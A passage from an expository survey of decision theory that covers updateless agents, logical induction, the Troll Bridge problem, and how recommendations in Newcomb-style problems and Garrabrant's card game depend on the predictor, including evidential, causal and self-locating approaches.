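Demski calls the method "a dirty trick" because it works only with a suitable f and provides no way of finding one. If f grows too fast, the agent has already calculated the forecast by the time it chooses a policy, and if f grows too slowly, the agent chooses using wild early probabilities. A slower f lets the agent commit before learning easier digits of pi, but the agent then takes longer to start behaving sensibly.

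In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, a follow-up post, Demski explains why this is awkward for updatelessness in general. Thinking longer is a kind of updating, which UDT is supposed to avoid, yet an agent that hasn't thought has no good basis for choosing a policy. Logical induction gives almost no guarantees about early probabilities. At a minimum, those probabilities would have to reflect their own unreliability, so that the agent didn't commit too soon.

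Richard Ngo asked whether an even shorter run of the inductor could decide how to use the short run. Soto replied that extra layers better protect the agent from learning too much but also give more control to the earliest, silliest probabilities, so the trade-off Soto sees in commitment races remains.

The Troll Bridge problem seems to defeat the method for any f that keeps growing. The agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 5 for staying put, but a troll blows up the bridge, leaving the agent with 0, if and only if the agent is crossing as one of its occasional random experiments. If the agent had a proof that crossing leads to 0, it would cross only as an experiment, so crossing would lead to 0. A proof of the claim would therefore make the claim true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a claim can prove the claim itself, so the agent eventually concludes that it should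 never cross. Demski hadn't checked this argument in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it in a comment.

The agent is also stuck with the policy it chose early, unless that policy includes a good way of reconsidering. Demski would prefer an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without conflicting with its earlier self.

### Observations that no policy covers

A policy settles in advance how the agent reacts to *plannable observations*, which are the observations in its histories. To choose a policy, the agent has to calculate things such as the expected utility of an action or the effect of one decision on another branch. The results also affect what the agent does, but the policy doesn't specify how to react to them, so they are *unplanned observations*. In Drescher's problem, the agent observes nothing before choosing and calculates the forecast, so the forecast is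 an unplanned observation.

The agent could add the results of its calculations to its histories and choose a policy that covers them too. But the table of histories would become far larger, and filling it in would require new calculations, such as how much the agent's action matters if it calculates that the action matters little. The policy wouldn't cover the results of these new calculations, so the same problem would recur. An agent with limited computing power therefore can't be updateless about everything. An agent that knows exactly how the world reacts to every policy avoids this regress, because its prior contains all the information it needs.

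It often shouldn't want to be. Let x be something the agent will find out and y its action, with f(x, y) the resulting utility. If the action has no effect on x, then

max over y of E[f(x, y)] ≤ E[max over y of f(x, y)].

The left side is the value of choosing before finding out x, and the right side is the value of choosing afterwards. Suppose the agent wins $1 for saying correctly whether the millionth digit of pi is even. It expects 50 cents if it answers before calculating the digit and $1 if it answers after. If the observation is plannable, the agent can get the higher value by writing down an answer for each possible x in advance, but if it is unplanned, the agent has to wait until it finds out x before choosing.

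### Leaving the choice to a later self

Suppose the agent can either commit to an action now or leave the choice to its later self, which will have done more thinking. Let now(A) be the expected utility of committing to action A now. If the agent waits, its later self will make its own estimate of the expected utility of A; call it later(A). Waiting is safe if, for every action A,

now(A) ≤ E[later(A)],

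where the expectation uses the agent's present beliefs. The later self will pick the action it rates highest, so

E[max later(A)] ≥ max E[later(A)] ≥ max now(A).

The agent therefore expects waiting to do at least as well as the best commitment it could make now. Under several assumptions, logical inductors given this choice come to favour waiting. The most doubtful of these assumptions is the inequality.

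The inequality fails if the agent's later estimates will be predictably wrong. It also fails against an opponent that can see present commitments but can't forecast later choices. For example, a weak predictor might look at the agent at noon and fill the opaque box only if the agent has already committed to one-boxing. The commitment is worth $1,000,000. If the agent waits, the box is empty, and its later self correctly calculates that one-boxing would earn nothing, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,000. For one-boxing, the inequality would require 1,000,000 to be at most 0.

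If the predictor could forecast the later choice, the agent would lose nothing by waiting, provided that its later self treated the forecast as dependent on that choice. Both sides of the inequality would then be $1,000,000. This reason to commit early therefore comes from the predictor's inability to forecast the later choice.

An experimental theory called UDT1.01 tries to let an agent use its later thinking without losing the benefits of commitment. It adds up an action's effects, but takes its beliefs about them from different times:

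- For effects on the future, the agent uses its current beliefs.
- For effects on something it observed earlier, such as whether a predictor filled a box, it uses the beliefs it had before that observation.
- For effects on other branches, it uses the latest beliefs it had before it knew which branch it was in.

Each effect on the past or on another branch is thus judged by the best-informed earlier self that could still have made a useful commitment. Another term corrects for the special power of early commitments, which a later self would overlook. The agent can still break an implied promise if the effects on the future turn out to be much larger than its earlier self expected. The theory estimates effects on the past and other branches with the influence measures used for locally affine environments. The theory is unfinished, because its proof of optimality relies on strong assumptions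 and the theory doesn't yet work when a logical inductor supplies the beliefs.

### Predictors that learn from past choices

Many real predictors have never seen the agent's code and predict its behavior from what it has done before. In *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (2023), followers who can't observe the leader's strategy best-respond to calibrated forecasts of it. *Responding to Promises* (2024) studies followers who consider both the leader's past strategies and its current commitment.

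Kosoy argues that a powerful agent will learn to one-box with a predictor weaker than itself. Because the predictor is simpler than the agent, the agent can have a hypothesis that describes it completely, and can learn that one-boxing for long enough causes the predictor to fill the box. For instance, if the predictor always predicts that the agent will repeat its last choice, one-boxing costs $1,000 now and adds $1,000,000 to the next round. That is worthwhile unless the agent values a dollar in the next round at less than a thousandth of a dollar now. If the predictor only analyses source code and ignores the agent's choices, Kosoy expects the agent to settle on two-boxing.

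Demski objected that an agent might care little about later rounds, or might be facing its last predictor. The predictor could then foresee that the agent will two-box and leave the box empty, whereas a predictable one-boxer would have got the million. Kosoy replied that an agent that cares mainly about the present round is right to two-box if its choice affects only later forecasts. If the predictor is accurate even in the first round, the agent must have some way of knowing this. It might have met many such predictors, and would then also have learned that one-boxing earns more.

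Kosoy doubts that Drescher's original problem is fair. The "predictor" could be one line of code that always defects, plus a comment that it does so only because it knows the agent will defect. Nobody should cooperate with that program in the hope of influencing it. Demski agrees that an agent should ignore some predictors because they are too weak, but still thinks the purely logical problems are useful for comparison.

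They came closer to agreement on a repeated game in which the predictor simulates the agent at the start of each round. The simulation succeeds only if the agent doesn't run any program that needs more computation than the predictor can do. According to Kosoy, the agent can learn that the predictor cooperates whenever the agent cooperates and avoids such programs. If the predictor can't be exploited, no other behaviour does better, so the agent learns to stay predictable even though it could still simulate the predictor.

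Learning is less reliable if the predictor is also a learner with goals of its own. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld (2023) considers agents that keep testing hypotheses about how to earn high rewards and follow the ones that work. These agents don't need to know the results of all their calculations in advance. For games between them, Oesterheld proves a folk theorem, which describes the outcomes that repeated play can sustain. Demski points out in the follow-up post that folk theorems usually allow a very wide range of outcomes, including some that are bad for everyone.

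## How the recommendation changes under other models of the predictor

In Garrabrant's card game, a predictor states a probability p that the agent's card is high, and the agent loses p² dollars. Whether the agent should ever show its card depends on the predictor. If the predictor knows the agent's policy and predicts as accurately as it can, the agent should never show its card. It then loses 25 cents on average, compared with 50 cents if it shows only low cards. Against some other predictors, the agent loses less by showing only low cards than by never showing its card.

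### Four predictors in the card game

Suppose the predictor knows nothing about the agent's policy and states ½ whenever it doesn't see the card. An agent that shows only low cards then loses nothing with a low card and 25 cents with a high one, an average of 12.5 cents. An agent that never shows its card loses 25 cents with either card, so the agent should show its low cards. More generally, if the predictor always states a fixed probability c when it doesn't see the card, hiding a low card costs c² dollars and showing it costs nothing. The agent can therefore choose to show low cards without knowing c, as long as it knows that its policy can't change c.

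This predictor might have based c on its experience with other agents. If none of them ever shows a card, c is ½. If they all show their low cards, c is 1, and each loses 50 cents on average instead of 25. Each agent still does better by showing its low cards, because a single agent has almost no effect on c.

Now suppose the predictor reads the agent's policy with probability r, and otherwise assumes that the agent never shows its card. Never showing costs 25 cents whether or not the predictor reads the policy. If the agent shows only low cards, its expected loss is

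½ × 0 + ½ × [r × 1 + (1 − r) × ¼] = (1 + 3r)/8.

This is more than ¼ when 1 + 3r > 2, so hiding every card is the better policy when r > 1/3. The threshold is the 25 cents that hiding a low card costs, divided by the 75 cents that the policy saves when the card is high and the predictor has read the policy. The same ratio was 0.1% in Newcomb's problem.

An agent that can randomise has a better option near the threshold. If it always hides a high card and shows a low one with probability q, its expected loss is

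r/(2(2 − q)) + (1 − r)(2 − q)/8.

With r at 1/3, both deterministic policies cost 25 cents, but showing a low card about 59% of the time costs 23.6 cents. The agent should always show low cards if r is below 1/5, never show them if r is above 1/2, and mix in between. Mixing helps here, though it didn't against the predictor that always knew the policy, because the agent is hedging between two predictors, one of which learns nothing from silence. As before, the gain disappears if the predictor foresees the draw.

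Suppose a hostile predictor wants only to cost the agent money but must tell the truth about any card it sees. It states 1 whenever the agent hides its card, so never showing costs a dollar. Showing only low cards costs 50 cents on average, so the agent should show low cards. If the predictor could lie, it would state 1 even after seeing a low card, and every policy would cost a dollar. Murphy, the imaginary opponent in infra-Bayesian theory, has less freedom, because a false forecast can lead to a contradiction.

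The hostile predictor also best-responds, but its best response to silence is the same against every policy. The recommendation therefore depends on what the predictor wants as well as on whether it best-responds. If the agent thinks the predictor is hostile with probability h and otherwise wants to be accurate, never showing costs ¼ + ¾h dollars and showing only low cards costs ½ dollar, so never showing is better when h is below ⅓.

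| Predictor | Loss if the agent never shows | Loss if it shows only low cards | Better policy | What the agent has to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the policy and wants to be accurate | 25 cents | 50 cents | Never show | What the predictor knows and wants |
| Ignores the policy and states ½ | 25 cents | 12.5 cents | Show low cards | That its policy doesn't affect the answer |
| Knows the policy with probability r, otherwise states ½ | 25 cents | 12.5 + 37.5r cents | Never show if r > 1/3 | Roughly how large r is |
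| Hostile, but truthful about a card it sees | 100 cents | 50 cents | Show low cards | That silence always brings the worst answer |

### Evidence from an action and evidence from a policy

The table takes each predictor's reactions as given. An evidential agent instead treats its own choices as evidence about the world, and that evidence can be either its next action or its whole policy. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) define both versions in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*. Their model includes a hidden state, such as whether a box is full, that can influence both what the agent does and what it observes. They think such links are common in ordinary life, and mention people judging whether their spouses will be faithful, whether their employees can be trusted and what their children intend. A forecaster with access to an AI system's source code could be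 more accurate than any of these people.

Let h be everything the agent has done and observed so far, a its next action, and e the observation that follows, which has utility u(e). The agent's beliefs μ cover the hidden state, its observations and its own actions. The *action-evidential* value of policy π is

Vₐ(π, h, a) = Σ μ(e | h, a) × [u(e) + Vₐ(π, h′, a′)],

where the sum covers every e, h′ is h extended by a and e, and a′ is what π prescribes after h′. The *policy-evidential* value also conditions on the rest of the plan:

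Vₚ(π, h, a) = Σ μ(e | h, a, π from now on) × [u(e) + Vₚ(π, h′, a′)].

Both values are zero after the last step, and they are equal when only one action remains. Under either theory, the agent must adopt a time-consistent policy, which prescribes the highest-value action after every history.

The two theories diverge in a problem about a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. The agent has an even chance of being infected. For a cost of 4, a doctor will remove any parasite. If the agent doesn't see the doctor, then:

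- If it is healthy, it meets a kitten.
- If it is infected, it meets a kitten with probability 0.2 and otherwise falls ill straight away. An infected agent that meets a kitten falls ill afterwards.

Illness lowers utility by 10, and petting the kitten raises it by 1. Infected agents pet kittens 80% of the time, and healthy ones 20% of the time. Under both theories, the agent does not pet the kitten, because petting it would be strong evidence of infection. An agent that meets a kitten and does not pet it has a 1/21 chance of being infected.

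The theories disagree about whether to see the doctor. Under the action-evidential theory, skipping the doctor is not evidence about the parasite, so the agent has a 40% chance of falling ill straight away. Skipping the doctor is then worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21), or about −4.3, so the agent sees the doctor instead, at a loss of 4. Under the policy-evidential theory, the plan to leave a kitten alone is already evidence of good health. This lowers the chance of falling ill straight away to 10/31, which makes skipping the doctor worth about −3.5, so the agent skips the doctor.

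But planning not to pet a kitten doesn't cure anyone. If half the agents that follow this plan are infected, they lose 5 on average. Conditioning on the policy works better with a predictor, because the forecast depends on the policy. With the parasite, the hidden state influences the behaviour. The beliefs μ don't distinguish these cases. Everitt and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem also starts with a hidden state, a box that is full with probability ½, and one-boxing is 99% likely if the box is full. The agent has to know the direction of the dependence as well as its strength to tell whether its policy is a useful guide.

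A policy-evidential agent still isn't updateless. Before the deal in the card game, it can calculate that never showing its card would cost only 25 cents. But once it sees a low card, it has just one decision left, and showing the card costs nothing. The policy of never showing is therefore not time-consistent, and both kinds of agent show their low cards.

The same thing happens in a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. With a 99% accurate predictor, looking and then one-boxing has a policy-evidential value of $990,000 but an action-evidential value of $500,000. As in the transparent problem, an agent of either kind would take both boxes after looking, so it avoids looking and takes one box, which is worth $990,000 by either measure. An updateless agent that also valued the policy of looking and then one-boxing at $990,000 could look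 and still take one box.

Causal decision theory has only one sequential version, because an agent that imagines intervening on its future actions learns nothing from them about the hidden state. Its recommendations still depend on which uncertainties the modeller assigns to the hidden state and which to chance. If the modeller merges all the hidden states into one, the causal agent starts to agree with the action-evidential one. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for assigning uncertainties to the hidden state or to chance.

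A causal agent would pay to commit itself to taking one box. For example, before the prediction it might be offered a contract that costs $300,000 and fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. Signing guarantees a full box and leaves the agent with $700,000. If it thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty, it expects $501,000 from taking both boxes without the contract, so it signs.

### An agent that may be inside the predictor

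A predictor might forecast a choice by running a copy of the agent and seeing what the copy does. If the copy can't tell that it is a copy, the agent can't be sure that it is the original. An agent that follows causal decision theory could then have a reason to one-box. One-boxing causes the predictor to put a million dollars in the box if the agent is the copy, and costs the agent $1,000 if it is the original. If the two cases are equally likely, one-boxing is worth 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500 more than two-boxing.

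In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask how far this idea extends. Much depends on how likely the agent thinks it is to be the copy. Suppose a 75% accurate predictor tosses a coin. On heads it fills the box at random, and on tails it runs a copy of the agent and fills the box if the copy one-boxes. The agent could be in three situations: the original after heads, the original after tails, or the copy after tails. "Halfers" keep the probability of tails at 1/2 and split it equally between the original and the copy, so they give 1/4 to being the copy. "Thirders" give 1/3 to each situation.

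With the usual prizes, a causal agent one-boxes whether it is a halfer or a thirder. If the transparent box instead holds $400,000, one-boxing has an ex ante value of $750,000 and two-boxing $650,000. A halfer calculates that one-boxing gains ¼ × $1,000,000 and costs ¾ × $400,000, a net loss of $50,000, and so two-boxes. A thirder calculates a net gain of about $67,000 and so one-boxes, which is the best policy.

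The general form of the thirder's rule comes from Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. It gives each situation s a credence proportional to how often the agent can expect to be in it under its policy:

P(s | π) = E[number of times s occurs | π] / Σ E[number of times s′ occurs | π],

where the sum covers every situation s′. If the predictor works only through exact copies, a causal agent with these credences is content to follow π precisely when no small shift towards any action would raise the ex ante value. The best policy always passes this test. The reason is that the agent's credence in each situation, multiplied by the effect of its action there and added up, is the slope of the ex ante value divided by the expected number of copies.

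We can apply Cooper and colleagues' method to the card game, which is not one of their examples. Suppose the agent always hides a high card. Before the deal, the predictor runs a copy of the agent and shows it a low card. When the predictor later sees no card, it will state ½ if the copy hid its card and 1 if the copy showed it. The copy sees a low card in every game and the original sees one in half of them, so an agent that sees a low card should assign credence 2/3 to being the copy.

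Suppose the agent expects to follow the policy of hiding its card. If it is the copy, showing the card raises the original's loss from 25 cents to a dollar. If it is the original, showing the card saves 25 cents. On average, showing costs 2/3 × 75 − 1/3 × 25, or about 42 cents. A causal agent therefore hides the card, even if it doesn't care what would have happened with a high one.

However, suppose the agent expects to show the card. If it is the copy, hiding the card would save 75 cents, but only when the original has a high card, so the average saving is 37.5 cents. If it is the original, hiding the card costs a dollar, because the predictor is already set to state 1. On average, hiding costs 1/3 × 100 − 2/3 × 37.5, or about 8 cents, so the agent shows the card. Both policies are ratifiable, although one costs twice as much as the other. The credences allow a causal agent to accept the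 best policy but don't guarantee that the agent will find it.

The problem also arises in one of Cooper and colleagues' own examples, a prisoner's dilemma between twins. One twin decides twice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Each time, she behaves as though she had simulated her sister three times and then followed the majority with probability 5/6. The sister, who decides once, should have credence 6/7 that she is one of the six simulations. Her ratifiable policies are to cooperate never, about 36% of the time, or about 88% of the time. The 88% policy is the best available to her, and the 36% policy is the worst.

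### Predictors that run no copies

A predictor that studies an agent's source code might calculate the agent's probabilities without running it. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent could still treat itself as possibly being the prediction, on the grounds that what an agent should identify with depends only on how that thing behaves. They extend the credences to any part of the world whose behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy:

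P(s | π) = ρ(s) × E[number of times s occurs | π] / Σ ρ(s′) × E[number of times s′ occurs | π].

The weight ρ(s) must be large enough to reflect how strongly the part of the world acting in situation s responds to the policy. If a predictor's behaviour could result from N simulations, the weight can be N. The agent also needs a rule for what its action would cause if it were that part of the world. Many combinations of weights and rules fit the same predictor, but they all make the same policies ratifiable, and the best policy is always among them.

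This version covers the predictor that reads the agent's probabilities in the card game. To fit the model, we can treat a loss of p² dollars as losing one dollar when two independent draws, each with probability p, both succeed. If high cards stay hidden, showing low cards less often always lowers the expected loss, so the only ratifiable policy is to hide low cards as well. Showing low cards was ratifiable when the predictor ran a single copy, but it no longer is.

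To use these credences, an agent needs to know how the predictor would respond to small changes in the agent's policy, but not what the predictor wants or how it would respond to a completely different policy. An updateless agent needs to know more than this to compare all its policies. The causal agent can settle on a bad policy because it uses only information about small changes.

The agent also has to give some credence to being something that doesn't observe what it observes. Suppose twins play a prisoner's dilemma wearing shoes of different colours. A causal agent that can see its own shoes might rule out being the other twin and defect. Cooper and colleagues therefore don't restrict the agent's credence to situations that match its observations. In the card game, the agent may likewise have to consider that it is part of a predictor that has seen no card.

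An agent can find the best policy without self-locating beliefs. In cousin_it's game trees, the agent chooses a strategy for the whole tree without assigning probabilities to where it is in the tree. Self-locating beliefs matter to a causal decision theorist, who wants a reason to carry out the strategy at the moment of choice.

For a causal agent, the recommendation also depends on which earlier viewpoint it uses to evaluate policies. If a predictor bases its forecast on the agent's DNA at birth, the agent still finds two-boxing better from any viewpoint after birth. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by defining ex ante value evidentially, so that it includes whatever the policy indicates about the prediction.

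### Where self-locating beliefs fail

The copies must be able to randomise independently. Suppose an agent can pay $1 for one of two boxes, or take neither. A predictor runs a copy of the agent and puts $3 in whichever box the copy doesn't take, or in a random box if the copy takes neither. If the agent and its copy toss separate coins, choosing a box at random earns 50 cents on average. If their draws always match, any box the agent takes is empty, so the best policy is to take neither. But an agent that expects to take neither also expects the $3 to be in a random box, so a causal agent values each box at $1.50 and pays for one.

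Jumps in the predictor's response cause a deeper problem. In one example, a Demon poisons a bottle of wine if it predicts any chance, however small, that the agent will drink it. Good wine is worth 1 to the agent, poisoned wine −100 and abstaining 0. The best policy is never to drink. An agent that expects to follow this policy also expects the wine to be safe. Drinking then gains 1 if the agent is the original, and its choice makes no difference if it is part of the Demon's prediction, because the original won't drink in any case. So the causal agent drinks if it gives any credence to being the original.

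Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable theory of self-locating beliefs avoids this result. Their proof assumes that, under such a theory, an agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of itself that exists, treats its action as making the copy's matching action more likely, and gives no credence to situations that can't occur under its policy. The agent would refuse to drink only if it gave some credence to the wine being poisoned, which its policy rules out.

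The Demon could be a best-responding predictor if it loses nothing by using poison and wants to poison anyone who might drink. The guarantees for smooth predictors cover the accurate predictor in the card game, but not best-responding predictors that jump between a finite set of responses.
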